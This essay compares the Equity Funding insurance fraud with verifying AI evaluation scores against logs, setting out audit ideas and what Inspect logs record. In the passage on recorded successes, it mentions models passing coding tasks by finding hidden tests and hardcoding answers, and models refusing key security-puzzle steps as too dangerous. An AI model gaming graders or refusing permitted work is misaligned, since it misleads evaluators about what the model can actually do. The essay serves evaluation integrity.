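# The Equity Funding fraud and the verification of AI evaluation results against their logs

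## What an audit checks and what an AI evaluation log records

A company that publishes a figure about itself usually also keeps the records behind it. For example, an insurer counts its own policies and reports the total, and an AI developer tests its own model and reports the score. Readers see only the published figure, which raises the question of what an outsider can check.

Equity Funding Corporation of America was a Los Angeles company that sold life insurance and mutual-fund shares, often as one package. Its staff invented policies, loans and bonds, and the company passed repeated audits before it collapsed in 1973. Its insurance subsidiary reported $3.2 billion of life insurance in force at the end of 1972, of which about $2.1 billion was fictitious, according to the accounting profession's inquiry, the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975).

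AI developers hold their own records, as Equity Funding did. Honest companies do too, so the comparison does not accuse the developers of fraud.

### From a total back to single records

An auditor checks the reported total first, then individual items behind it. Suppose a lender reports that its customers owe it $100 million. The auditor lists every loan with the borrower's name, full account number and balance, adds up the balances, and compares the sum with the figure in the company's main ledger. The auditor then picks individual loans, checks that the files contain a signed note for each, and may also write to the borrowers to ask how much they owe. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) considered roughly these steps customary for loans like Equity Funding's.

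Few audits examine every item. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), auditors of US public companies may test all the items, select particular ones (such as very large or odd-looking ones), or draw a sample. They may not project results from hand-picked items onto the rest. If a share *f* of the items is false and the auditor draws *n* at random from a long list, the chance of drawing no false item is about (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 5% false and 60 draws, that is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or 4.6%. A modest random sample should therefore catch a large fraud, provided the auditor can recognise a false item on examining it. If forged paperwork makes false items look genuine, a larger sample does not solve the problem.

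Auditors check a set of records for existence, meaning that each recorded item is real, and for completeness, meaning that everything that happened was recorded. To check existence, they start with the record and look for the items it lists. If a bicycle shop's stock list shows 40 bicycles, someone counts the bicycles in the storeroom. Checking completeness requires starting with evidence from outside the record, because missing items can't be found by studying the record alone. A café owner who suspects that some cash sales never reached the till can take the kitchen's order slips and look for each one in the till record.

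Confirmation is evidence that an auditor gets directly from an outside party. For example, a landlord seeks confirmation by writing to a prospective tenant's employer to ask about the salary, instead of relying on a payslip the tenant supplied. The reply is weak evidence unless the landlord gets the employer's address from somewhere other than the tenant.

Auditors write to borrowers even when the company has a file on every loan. PCAOB's general rule is that evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and this is mostly because outside evidence is harder to fake. To put a false loan on its books, a company needs a blank form and somebody willing to fill it in, and AICPA noted that a client's own forms are often relatively easy to falsify. To fake the borrower's reply, the company needs an outside accomplice or has to intercept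 the auditor's letter. A real borrower also has a reason to object if the balance is too high.

Auditors can still use a company's internal records as evidence. The PCAOB considers these records more reliable when the company has effective controls over them, such as a rule that no employee can alter an entry alone. But an auditor who relies on information from the company has to test its accuracy and completeness, or test those controls.

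Outside evidence also has limits. The AICPA listed forgery, collusion and unrecorded transactions as things that even the most extensive audit can miss. An auditor can always check further, such as whether the signature on a confirmation is real and whether the signer had the authority to sign, and there is no natural end to this. Auditors settle for reasonable assurance and go further only if something has made them suspicious.

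### From a task to a score

An AI evaluation tests an AI model on a set of tasks, and evaluators report the result as one or more scores. The model is typically a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical evaluation using Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles. Each puzzle hides a string of characters called a flag, and the solver has to break into something to find it.

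The harness, the software that runs the test, gives the model the text of a puzzle. The model then works as an agent, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next. The scaffold is the code that keeps this loop going and passes the commands to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where a mistake does no harm. The model could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt and submit any number of guesses at the flag. The grader compared each guess with the right flag and recorded a pass or a fail. Dubois and colleagues ran the set ten times, for a total of 400 graded attempts.

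Not every task has an answer that a program can match against a string. For code, the grader often runs a set of tests. For free text it may be a person or a second language model, and then the second model's version and instructions affect the result as well. An international network of government AI institutes asks evaluators to disclose both, in AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

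The score also depends on how the grades are combined. The simplest rule is to average them, so each success among the 400 attempts adds a quarter of a percentage point. Another rule counts a task as solved if any of its ten attempts succeeded. A model that solves every task in three of its ten attempts scores 30% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

The harness also affects the score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that evaluators have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for one model, LLaMA 65B, on the same multiple-choice test because they used different harnesses. Since honest evaluators can get such different results, a gap between scores is weak evidence of misreporting until somebody has checked the underlying records.

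### What a full log holds

Those records make up the evaluation log. Dubois and colleagues include in it everything the model received and produced, including its reasoning, commands and answers, along with what the tools and the sandbox returned and details such as times, token counts and error codes. The transcript is the part of the log that shows, step by step, what the model received and produced on one task.

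Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a good example because UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes every field. The log file starts with facts about the whole run, followed by one record for each attempt at each task. The entry below is an invented example for a coding task, with the field names put into plain words.

| Field | Invented content | What it is for |
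|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | 7f3c-0412 | Distinguishes this run from every other run of the same evaluation |
| Planned and completed | 200 attempts planned, 200 completed | Shows whether any attempts dropped out along the way |
| Model | examplelab/model-a, version of 14 September | Fixes which version produced the answers |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; limit of 500,000 tokens | Fixes how much randomness and how much effort the test allowed |
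| Code version | Commit a91e4d7, no unsaved changes | Identifies the evaluation code, so that others can obtain the same code |
| Task and attempt | csv-parser-17, attempt 2 of 5 | Links the grade to one task and one try |
| Input | "Fix the parser so that commas inside quotation marks do not split a field." | Shows what the model had to do |
| Target | All 12 hidden tests pass | States what counts as success |
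| Transcript | 9 steps: opens the file, runs the visible tests, edits 13 lines, runs the tests again, submits | Shows how the model reached its answer |
| Output | The edited file | Gives the grader, or a later checker, something to grade |
| Grade | 1 (12 of 12 tests passed) | Feeds into the score |
| Grade history | No edits | Shows whether anyone changed the grade afterwards, and why |
| Errors | One call to the model timed out and the harness repeated it | Separates technical failures from wrong answers |
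| Times | 14:02:11 to 14:09:47 | Allows comparison with other records, such as computing bills |
| Request identifiers | 10 (9 steps and one repeat) | Lets the company that hosts the model find the same calls in its own records |

The request identifiers come closest to what an auditor would call a lead for confirmation. If a university tests a model over the internet, the hosting company has its own record of each call. But if a developer tests its own model on its own servers, the identifiers can be checked only against the developer's own records.

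How much a log contains also depends on the software's settings. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw traffic with the model's server only for the first few calls and for errors. Users can switch off the detailed record of each task. Recording less can be practical, since a single log can run to several gigabytes.

Very little of this reaches the public. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results and checked them for the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature and the limit on output length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. For 180 pairs of model and test, they had reports from both the developer and an outside party. The outside parties' reports included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' reports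 included 0.0%. Some of the gap may exist because the import missed settings published in an appendix, but this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The missing settings matter because they are needed to repeat the test, which is the obvious alternative to inspecting somebody's log. Auditors call this reperformance. Batzner and colleagues tried it on three models and fourteen tests for which the original task-by-task records were public. On one test, the grades agreed for roughly 92% of items, about what one would expect given the randomness in the models' answers. On another, the original and the repeat had used different examples, so the results couldn't be compared. They could trace such differences because they had item-level records for both runs. From two headline scores alone, they would have learned little more than that the scores differed. Even a second score is rare, as Reuel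 and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-test pairs.

Developers have some good reasons to hold material back. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which ruins the test, and some evaluations contain instructions for making weapons or breaking into computers. The AAIMES Network accepts both reasons and suggests giving trusted bodies more material than the public. AI evaluation has no settled practice for any of this, whereas the accounting profession formally adopted its ten auditing standards in 1948 and 1949. In a 2026 call for comments, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge" (CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

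### Four questions to ask of a log

Suppose an outsider gets the log of 200 entries, including the invented one, and the developer has published a score of 71%. Four things could still be wrong, and each has to be ruled out separately.

To check whether the score follows from the log, the outsider applies the stated scoring rule to the 200 grades and sees whether the result is 71%. The PCAOB calls this recalculation. It requires little more than the log and the rule.

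A recorded success may not deserve to count. The entry has a grade of 1 because 12 hidden tests passed. The model may have repaired the parser, or it may have found the hidden tests and written code that returns the 12 expected answers and fails on anything else. The grade would be the same either way, and only the transcript would show which happened. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes examples of cheating by models that CAISI found and fixed in its own evaluations. Grades can also understate a model's skill. Dubois and colleagues looked into an unexpectedly low score on security puzzles and found that in some failed attempts the model had declined to take key steps, often calling them too dangerous, which made those failures poor evidence about its skill.

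The existence question is whether the log is genuine. Anyone with a text editor could write the invented entry, including its timestamps and request identifiers, without running a model. UK AISI writes in Inspect's documentation, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it." The warning is about the danger of running code that a stranger's log names, but it also applies to using the log as evidence. Inspect's tool for correcting grades preserves the old value, the editor's name and the reason, which helps people who want to leave a trail. But Inspect also lets a user change a log and write it back to disk, so an empty edit history proves little by itself.

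A log helps least with checking completeness, which here means whether any runs are missing. A log that shows 200 attempts planned and 200 completed gives some assurance that no attempt was dropped from that run. It doesn't show whether the developer ran the whole evaluation six times and published the best result, because each run has its own file and the other five may be missing. Auditors face the same problem. After Equity Funding, AICPA suggested that auditors should sometimes write to policyholders to confirm that their policies were real. But auditors can only write to policyholders who are on record, and AICPA cautioned in the same passage that such letters "cannot be expected to disclose unrecorded policies".

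## How Equity Funding made false records and got them past its auditors

Equity Funding called its package of fund shares and life insurance a "program". In an example from the AICPA, a customer bought $1,000 of shares in a mutual fund, which pools many people's money and invests it. The customer pledged the shares as security for a $400 loan from Equity Funding, which paid the first year's premium on a life insurance policy. In later years the customer bought more shares and borrowed against them to pay the next premiums. After ten years the customer sold enough shares to repay the loans. If the remaining shares were worth as much as the customer had put in, the ten years of insurance had cost nothing. In *Those daring young con men of equity funding*, a Fortune article, Robertson (1973) described this as the salesmen's pitch.

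Several companies in the group handled each sale. A marketing company sold the policy and kept the loan records. A life insurer, which the group bought in 1967, issued most of the policies, and the parent company settled what the two owed each other. On a new policy, the marketing company owed the insurer the first premium, and the insurer owed the marketing company a sales commission of about the same size, so no cash passed between them. The customer had also signed a promissory note for the premium instead of paying cash. The insurance half of a genuine sale therefore consisted largely of documents and ledger entries, and an invented sale could look much the same.

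Staff falsified both the loans and the policies. The AICPA treated these as two separate schemes because the false entries in one did not match those in the other.

### Invented loans

The older scheme inflated the total of customers' loans. An employee entered a larger total in the ledger and recorded the increase as commission income, so assets and profit rose by the same amount. *How to audit a known fraud* (Grosman, 1976) reports that the scheme took one entry a month or quarter. Grosman's firm, Touche Ross, audited the company after the collapse.

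Accounts differ on when the fraud began. The AICPA thought it might go back to 1964. Robertson was almost certain of it only from 1966 on, and Grosman wrote that the wrongdoing started before the company first sold shares to the public in 1964. Grosman called the case an ordinary securities fraud, meant to push up the share price. According to Flory and Cooper's *Equity Funding* (1976), the price rose from $6 in 1964 to $80 in 1969. The high price helped the company buy other businesses.

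Until 1969, staff told anyone who asked where the extra loans came from that the amounts were "reciprocal commissions", a share of the brokers' earnings that brokerage houses passed back to Equity Funding. According to this story, the company was not supposed to receive this money, so it had to disguise it as customers' loans. Admitting this small impropriety gave listeners a reason not to ask for documents.

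The auditors accepted an unsupported amount even in 1968, when the company's treasurer disappeared at the start of the audit and the books vanished too. A new controller rebuilt the accounts, but he could not find customers' loans to support $13.5 million of a $36.3 million total. Colleagues told him the $13.5 million was reciprocal commissions. He insisted that the auditors be told, and they agreed to leave the amount in the total without seeking confirmation. These details come from the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Julian S. H. Weiner* (1978), the appeal ruling in the criminal case against three of the auditors.

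After 1969, staff instead recorded false loans for false premiums. About $34 million of the customers' loans, or 49%, did not exist at the end of 1971, and a year later the figure was $61 million, or 61%. According to the AICPA, the entries made little sense to anyone who knew the business. The marketing company recorded commissions on fund shares as increases in what customers owed, although these commissions normally arrived in cash and belonged to a different company in the group. It also booked commissions on renewal premiums, which it had no right to receive.

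Staff later turned some of the false loans into other false assets. In 1969 the company borrowed $9.1 million through an international brokerage firm. Instead of recording a debt, staff recorded the cash as a reduction in customers' loans, as if customers had repaid them. Omitting the debt was a failure of completeness, which the lender noticed easily because it knew the loan should be there. After the lender asked why its loan did not appear in the published accounts, staff added the debt in 1970 and, to balance it, invented a $9.1 million loan to Grandson, a Liechtenstein shell company that Equity Funding secretly controlled.

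Another shell company, Estudios in Panama, supposedly bought the right to some future commissions for $18 million. According to the Ninth Circuit, Equity Funding made the deal look real by sending $2 million of its own money through two shell companies in Europe and taking it back as the buyer's down payment.

When Equity Funding went bankrupt in April 1973, its false or inflated assets came to $143.4 million. Customers' loans made up $62.3 million, and investments, exploration costs and sums supposedly due from others made up $37.7 million. Another $35.4 million came from overstating the life insurer's worth to its parent, and $8 million was commercial paper (short-term company debt) that did not exist. For comparison, Robertson put the profits Equity Funding reported over its entire history at about $75 million.

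### Invented policies

The second scheme brought in cash as well as paper profits. It depended on reinsurers, which are insurers that pay another insurer to take over policies and most of their later premiums. A reinsurer typically paid 100% to 120% of a policy's first-year premium. Equity Funding's insurance subsidiary got about 180%, and 190% in some later deals, because it made an unusual guarantee that customers representing 85% of the first-year premiums would pay again in the second year, and that it would make up any shortfall.

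The insurer kept the first premium as part of the 180%, so the reinsurer paid it only about 80% of the premium in cash. On a genuine policy with a $100 premium, the insurer had the $100 and another $80 from the reinsurer, less the cost of selling the policy. An invented policy had no customer to pay the premium, but the reinsurer still paid the $80, and the insurer counted it as income at once.

In the second year, the insurer owed the reinsurer about 90% of each renewal premium, but nobody was paying these premiums on the invented policies. To raise the money, staff invented more policies and reinsured those.

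A simplified example shows how fast the need grew. Suppose staff invent policies with $100 a year in premiums and reinsure them all. Each year they record 15% of the false policies as lapsed and pay the reinsurers 90% of the premiums on the rest. They raise the money by inventing and reinsuring new policies.

| Year | Owed on older false policies | Premiums on new false policies | Premiums on all false policies |
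|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $77 | $96 | $181 |
| 3 | $138 | $173 | $326 |
| 4 | $250 | $312 | $589 |
| 5 | $451 | $564 | $1,064 |

The company has $80 to spend in the first year and nothing extra after that, yet the false business grows by about 81% a year.

An accountant made a fuller calculation for Robertson, starting from policies with $1 million in premiums. By the fifth year the company would have to invent $250 million of insurance. In the tenth year alone it would have to invent more than $3.7 billion, and it would then be claiming over $7 billion of false insurance in force. (Insurance in force is the amount payable if the policyholders die, which is many times the premiums.)

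Equity Funding's false insurance in force rose from about $1.3 billion at the end of 1971 to $2.1 billion a year later, when it made up about two-thirds of the reported total. Almost all the business the company sent to reinsurers in 1972 was false.

The sources also disagree about when the company began inventing policies. The AICPA dated the first invented policies to 1969. Robertson thought the policies reinsured that year were probably all genuine and that the inventing began in 1970, when investors were avoiding mutual funds and the company had fewer real policies to reinsure. The 1970 results show the motive. The insurer supplied 43% of the group's reported profit, which rose by 9% but would have fallen by 24% without the insurer.

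It is less clear how anyone expected to end the fraud. One insider told Robertson of a hope that real sales would grow enough to replace the false ones. He told a joke with the punch line "We've been lucky so far" when asked how the auditors would fail to notice.

Staff made the false policies resemble real ones. They recorded lapses and deaths among the imaginary customers, chiefly to deceive the reinsurers, and falsified records of spending on medical examinations and credit reports so that it kept pace with premiums. The company paid state taxes on the imaginary customers' premiums. A few young women in a small office a couple of miles from headquarters wrote applications and health records for the policies, apparently without understanding what the documents were for. The plan was for every false policy to have a file, but the work was far from finished when the company collapsed.

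Most genuine policies came with a loan, so false policies on the insurer's books needed false loans of the right size on the marketing company's books. Staff never matched the two, and the accounts between the companies failed to balance. At the end of 1972 the insurer's books showed $24 million due from the parent. Staff settled this with $24 million of bonds that did not exist, and they soon had to invent a bank to support the story.

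### What the computer did

Employees at Equity Funding prepared the main false entries by hand, so the AICPA preferred the term "computer-assisted fraud" to the newspapers' "computer fraud". Grosman found no computer involvement until at least 1969. The computer became useful once staff had to invent insurance policies, because an insurer needs a detailed record for each one.

In 1972 staff used the computer to rebuild the insurer's records for the whole year, including its journals, policy files and general ledger. They spread the false entries over the year because a large block of new policies in a single month or quarter would have looked suspicious. Clerks could have done this by hand, but only with an enormous amount of work. The company let people from outside the computer department use its machines and files, and they did much of the processing. In Grosman's view, this required weaker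 controls than one would expect and poorly connected systems, but no special technology.

Flory and Cooper add that secret codes linked the false policies, so that a program could leave them out of a printout meant for auditors. The codes also helped expose the scheme inside the company. Robertson reported that the false business was recorded under "Department 99", which management described as a mass-marketing operation. Some data-processing employees knew that the department never billed anyone, and they wondered why.

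The computer's other main job was to produce a list of customers' loans. The real loans added up to far less than the total in the ledger, so staff inserted amounts into the printed total with no loans behind them. They inserted $2 million for the 1969 accounts and $10 million a year later. Frank West, a member of the audit team, checked the second total by adding up a few sample pages and scaling the result to the whole list. His estimate was far below the printed total, but his superiors did not pursue the discrepancy.

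For the 1972 audit, staff produced a list that did add up. They repeated genuine loans until they reached the desired total, which turned about 20,000 programs into 50,000. To hide the repeats, they left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Three digits allow only 1,000 different endings, so about 20 genuine loans would have shared each ending anyway, and a repeated number did not look suspicious.

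Few accountants seem to have concluded that they needed new methods for computerised books. In November 1973, Flory and Cooper asked 500 accounting firms and practitioners whether the case had led to changes. Of the 105 who gave usable answers, 3% had formally changed their approach. This figure is a rough guide at best, because most did not reply and the survey took place about eight months after the fraud was exposed.

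### How the checks failed

Seidman & Seidman, the firm that audited the 1972 accounts, chose 2,000 lines from the padded loan list to confirm with the borrowers. A conspirator got hold of the selection and ran it back through the computer to find the names and addresses.

Most of the selected lines gave the conspirators no trouble, because even a repeated line referred to a genuine loan, which its borrower would truthfully confirm. They had a problem only when the auditors picked the same loan twice, because one borrower would then get two letters. If the repeats were spread evenly, this would have happened about 60 times in a sample of 2,000. Staff addressed the extra letters to colleagues and friends, who sent back the right answers. Robertson heard a story that some of the names came from the guest list for the chief actuary's wedding.

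Letters to borrowers test whether a loan exists, but nearly every line on this list matched a real loan. The auditors needed names and full account numbers to find the padding, and the AICPA considered both customary on such a list. Checking an AI evaluation log one attempt at a time would have a similar weakness, because a copied record of a real success would pass.

The auditors also asked to see loan files. If they had picked the same loan twice, staff gave them the papers of another loan with the same balance and the same last three digits, or forged some. When auditors asked about false policies, the insurer's staff forged a policy, an application and a medical report, or brought out the file of a real customer whose policy had ended. The false records therefore did not have to be complete, as long as staff had enough warning to prepare the files that somebody wanted to see.

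Equity Funding claimed that American National Bank and Trust Co., a real bank in Chicago, was holding its imaginary bonds for safekeeping. Staff went to Chicago and rented an office at another address under the name "American National Trust". They sent letters to this office addressed to "American National Bank", so that postal workers would get used to delivering them there. When the auditors wanted the bank to confirm the bonds, staff addressed the request to the rented office and gave it to the auditors to post.

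An Equity Funding officer went to Chicago to receive the auditors' confirmation letter. When it had not come after several days, the conspirators feared that it had gone to the real bank, but the auditors had forgotten to post it. When it finally arrived, the officer apparently signed it and sent it back. The auditors had asked for the right kind of evidence but had let the company choose the address. The AICPA observed that verifying the address was already a customary part of confirmation.

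### The reinsurer's accountants

Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, one of the eight largest accounting firms, may have come closest to finding the false policies, although it was not one of Equity Funding's auditors. Ranger National Life was the reinsurer in the largest agreement that Robertson described, and it stood to lose heavily if the policies were worthless. The president of Ranger's parent company had no particular suspicion, but he sent in the accountants to make sure that the policyholders weren't "fenceposts".

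A Peat Marwick accountant and a Ranger official made three visits. The first, in early 1970, covered policies that were presumably genuine. On the second, in early 1971, they found problems, such as missing files, with more than 20% of the policies they sampled. The obvious next step was to write to the policyholders, but Fred Levin, Equity Funding's second-ranking executive, had always forbidden auditors to do so, saying it would upset the salesmen.

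Peat Marwick instead sent 66 letters to salesmen at the company's branch offices, and 49 came back confirming the policies. One participant in the fraud had the impression that headquarters had told the branches that the letters were a mistake and that they should confirm and return them. Some offices missed the message, and a few replies were negative. Conspirators then planned to sit in the Los Angeles headquarters, pose as salesmen around the country, and "confirm" policies by speakerphone while the accountant listened. Robertson could not establish whether they carried out the plan.

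On the third visit, later in 1971, Equity Funding's managers said they were too busy to help. The accountants left and did not return. A quarter of the letters had produced no confirmation, and the company was now refusing to cooperate. Together, these facts should have worried a reinsurer a great deal. Robertson does not explain why Ranger let the matter drop.

### Two auditors and a missing link

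Until 1972 the parent and the insurer had different auditors. Haskins & Sells, another of the eight largest firms, audited the insurer from 1968 to 1971. A small Los Angeles firm, Wolfson, Weiner, Ratoff & Lapin, audited the parent.

An insurer's auditor would normally trace a policy to the customer's payment for it. At Equity Funding, the premiums on programs appeared only as amounts due from the marketing company, and the parent later settled them in lump sums that nobody could trace to particular customers. Haskins & Sells reasoned that the policyholders must exist because premium income kept arriving from the parent, but that income was mostly ledger entries by an affiliated company. The notes that customers had supposedly signed were in the marketing company's files, and the AICPA said the insurer's auditor should have tested those files or asked the other auditor to do it.

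Haskins & Sells maintained that it had always written to the banks that held the insurer's assets and received their replies directly. This may be true, and the banks may have replied honestly. The parent raised $20 million from investors in December 1970 and $35 million in December 1971, and Robertson reported signs that some of it went to the insurer to hold during the audit. The AICPA found that the parent transferred $16 million in cash to the insurer in 1971. A bank can truthfully confirm that a company has money on the day of the audit, but its reply doesn't show whether the money came from customers' premiums.

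In 1972, Seidman & Seidman took over both audits, which had been divided between firms. The padded loan list and the rented office date from the same year.

No auditor wrote to a policyholder until rumours of fraud had begun, partly because of Levin's ban and partly because auditors of life insurers did not usually do this. They saw little reason for anyone to invent a policy. A policy is a promise to pay money, so under insurers' accounting rules an invented one would add to a company's liabilities and reduce its current earnings. Reinsurance reversed the incentive, because the reinsurer took over the liability and paid cash for the policy.

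One warning sign was in public documents. In a prospectus, a document for investors, Equity Funding said that it had sold $226.3 million of life insurance in 1966, most of it policies of the Pennsylvania Life Insurance Company. Pennsylvania Life's own prospectus said that Equity Funding had sold $58.6 million of its insurance. Even if "most" meant barely over half, Equity Funding was claiming about $113 million, nearly twice Pennsylvania Life's figure. Pennsylvania Life had no obvious reason to understate its sales. Apparently no auditor or regulator noticed the discrepancy until the financial weekly Barron's compared the two prospectuses in April 1973, after the fraud had come out.

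### Could an ordinary audit have caught it?

Seidman & Seidman's explanation was that no audit can withstand a conspiracy among a company's managers. The firm had a good deal at stake, because it had merged with the Los Angeles office of Wolfson, Weiner, Ratoff & Lapin in February 1972 and signed the audit report on Equity Funding's 1971 accounts a month later. *Memorandum to the President* (Seidman, 1974), by the firm's former managing partner, lists 143 hours of work by the firm's own staff before it issued the report, including 95 hours observing a ranching subsidiary's cattle.

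In August 1976 Seidman's old firm told its partners that standard audit procedures were "relatively weak weapons against scheming executives" and that auditors had uncovered none of the several dozen management frauds of recent years. At the time, the firm was settling a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, over its work for Equity Funding and other clients. It rejected the charges but agreed to an outside review of its auditing and a temporary ban on taking new audit clients with publicly traded shares.

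The argument still has some merit. Grosman counted at least 15 people who took a direct part in the fraud, and they could supply forged papers and arrange false replies from people who appeared to be outsiders.

In 1975 the AICPA's committee came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that customary audit procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. The company's internal controls were so weak that an auditor should have done more testing than usual. Commission income had also risen without a matching rise in the commissions the marketing company paid its salesmen, and staff had to relabel other costs to restore the normal relationship between the two in the group's accounts. The committee did not think a larger conspiracy was harder to detect, because more false accounts leave more evidence and more people may talk.

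The committee made exceptions for some items that customary procedures might not have exposed. These included the sums due from Estudios and Grandson, because Equity Funding secretly controlled both companies and could answer letters on their behalf. They also included $2 million of commercial paper supposedly held by one of the group's own banks. Together these items come to $23.8 million, or about 17% of the false and inflated assets. Collusion is a good explanation for how they got past the auditors, but a weaker one for how a list of loans with no names on it did.

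The committee also had an interest in the answer, because a finding that the profession's standards were adequate spared the AICPA's members new and expensive duties. Flory and Cooper noted that the committee recommended only minor changes and took care not to assign fault, at a time when many civil lawsuits were pending. It did not establish what the auditors had done, which was outside its instructions. Two of the five members objected to publishing the report before the important lawsuits were over, partly because readers might take the lack of recommended changes as a sign that the audits had been deficient. The committee had not gathered the evidence to prove that, although it is a natural reading.

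Much of that evidence came out in court. In May 1975 a jury convicted Julian Weiner, the partner in charge of the parent company's audits, along with Marvin Lichtig and Solomon Block, who had supervised the work one after the other. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 1978. Witnesses testified that the auditors had not tested the company's internal controls or followed basic standards for confirming accounts. In the 1968 accounts, somebody had put the share of programs that had ended, 7 out of about 390, at 18% instead of 1.8%, which made one figure $6.7 million instead of $667,000. The auditors' papers included the note "To be revised", but the wrong figure still went into the published accounts.

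Other evidence suggested much more than carelessness. After West found the $10 million hole, company officials made up an explanation. Samuel Lowell, Equity Funding's finance chief, testified that he offered Block a trip to Rome if he would cooperate. Block raised no further questions after receiving the explanation. Lowell also testified that he had false confirmations made several times at Weiner's request, and that Block pointed out the unlikely postmarks on some of the envelopes. Lichtig bought Equity Funding shares while auditing the company, then left to become one of its officers. The trial judge thought that the three had been victims of the fraud at first but must later have learned of it and helped it along.

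On the invented loans, the trial record mostly supports the committee, because West's arithmetic was an ordinary procedure and it worked. But the record also supports a stronger version of the collusion argument than Seidman & Seidman's, because the people who were supposed to follow up had joined the collusion. Stricter auditing standards would not have helped much with that. Auditors who depended less on this client might have done better, since Equity Funding supplied a large part of the Los Angeles firm's business. Equity Funding's president, Stanley Goldblum, had resisted pressure from Wall Street to replace the firm with a better-known one.

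The committee's case is weaker on the invented policies. The convictions of the parent's auditors do not explain why Haskins & Sells and Peat Marwick also failed to expose the fraud. The committee proposed tracing policies to the customers' loans in the marketing company's records. This had a fair chance of working, because staff had never matched the false loans to the false policies. But the staff could have forged a note for each policy an auditor picked, just as they forged the other papers. Letters to the policyholders, sent to addresses obtained outside the company, would have been much harder to defeat, but customary practice did not call for them.

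## How the fraud was exposed and how long confirmation took

The SEC began receiving complaints about Equity Funding around 1968, some five years before the fraud was exposed. In *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr*, Garrett (1973) told a Senate subcommittee what the agency had known and when. Garrett, who had become the SEC's chairman after the collapse, defended his staff's judgement, but he attached their memos and a dated chronology, which are less flattering.

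### Warnings before 1973

The first complaints were about delays in carrying out customers' orders. After the SEC's Los Angeles office made inquiries, Equity Funding changed some procedures and hired an experienced lawyer to see that it followed the rules. Lawrence Williams, who was in charge of compliance in 1973, had been an enforcement officer at the SEC. He told Robertson that Goldblum had completely deceived him.

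Late in 1971 a local lawyer reported a more serious rumour, that the company's accounts misstated its assets. SEC staff questioned several present and former finance officers and accountants. These witnesses said that salesmen had run the company in its early years and neglected the records, and that qualified accountants had since fixed the problem. The staff concluded that the allegation had no basis. In mid-1973 they learned that at least one witness had withheld what he knew, and had apparently tried to make the company's managers pay for his silence.

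The staff had asked the people who kept the accounts whether the accounts were honest. The answer included an admission of past sloppiness, which probably made it easier to believe, much like the earlier story about reciprocal commissions. The chronology contains no sign that anyone asked a borrower or a bank.

In January 1972 the Los Angeles office recommended a 600-hour inspection of Equity Funding. The unit responsible had two lawyers and one examiner, who also handled the region's other mutual-fund investigations and court cases. The inspection would have taken all three about five weeks. The office therefore proposed a joint task force with two California agencies, and the task force practised on a smaller company, Zenith Funding. Fourteen months later the Equity Funding inspection had still not taken place.

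### One informant, two routes

Ronald Secrist joined Equity Funding's life insurer in 1970 and later moved to Bankers National, another insurer in the group. Jim Smith, the vice-president who ran the group's life insurers, fired him in February 1973. In early March, Secrist reported the fraud to New York State's insurance department and to Raymond Dirks, a New York analyst who advised large investors on insurance shares.

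Sources differ by a day on when Secrist told Dirks. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983) gives 6 March, and Robertson's article gives 7 March. Both dates are defensible, because Markun, an SEC administrative judge, found in *In the Matter of The Boston Company Institutional Investors, Inc* (1978) that Secrist telephoned Dirks on the 6th and met him for a long lunch on the 7th. The case concerned share sales in the weeks before the collapse.

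At lunch Secrist said that a third of the insurer's policies, about 40,000, were invented. He had taken part in a session where employees forged files, and he showed Dirks two sample confirmation letters in the names of "Crist" and "Secret". He underestimated the share of false policies, which was nearer two-thirds by the end of 1972. He also wrongly believed that Haskins & Sells had dropped the insurer as a client out of unease; Equity Funding had replaced the firm.

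Secrist was wary of regulators because he understood that employees who had gone to the SEC in this or similar cases had got nowhere, and that their reports had not stayed confidential. Levin had once worked at the Illinois insurance department, and Secrist had heard a rumour that Equity Funding had paid off somebody there. Secrist told Dirks that he had not approached any state regulator, but according to Robertson he visited the New York department that same day. Either he went there after lunch or he misled Dirks. Dirks did not learn of the visit until 19 March.

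New York's officials checked that the group's New York insurer could cover its own policies, then passed the allegation to California, which informed Illinois. On 9 March, Edward Germann of California's insurance department discussed the allegation with Leslie Ogg, a lawyer at the SEC's Los Angeles office.

Germann's words were later disputed. Garrett testified that Germann mentioned possibly overstated assets and slow payments to customers, but no invented policies. The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that Germann had passed on Secrist's charges of fraud. Ogg's memo supports Garrett, since it contains nothing about invented policies. But it does record an allegation that Equity Funding had confirmed sales of fund shares before the shares were issued, which should have been alarming enough.

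Ogg told Germann that people had made similar allegations before. The two agreed that this informant might be a former officer and was probably better informed than earlier disgruntled employees. Even so, Ogg recommended that the SEC put off any inspection "until next year when more personnel are available" if the informant could not supply details. A secretary typed the memo a week later. Gerald Boltz, the head of the office, was ill and first saw it on 26 March.

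The earlier complaints seem to have worked against Secrist. The SEC had looked into them and found nothing, so Ogg concluded that Secrist was telling him nothing new.

### Eighteen days of examination

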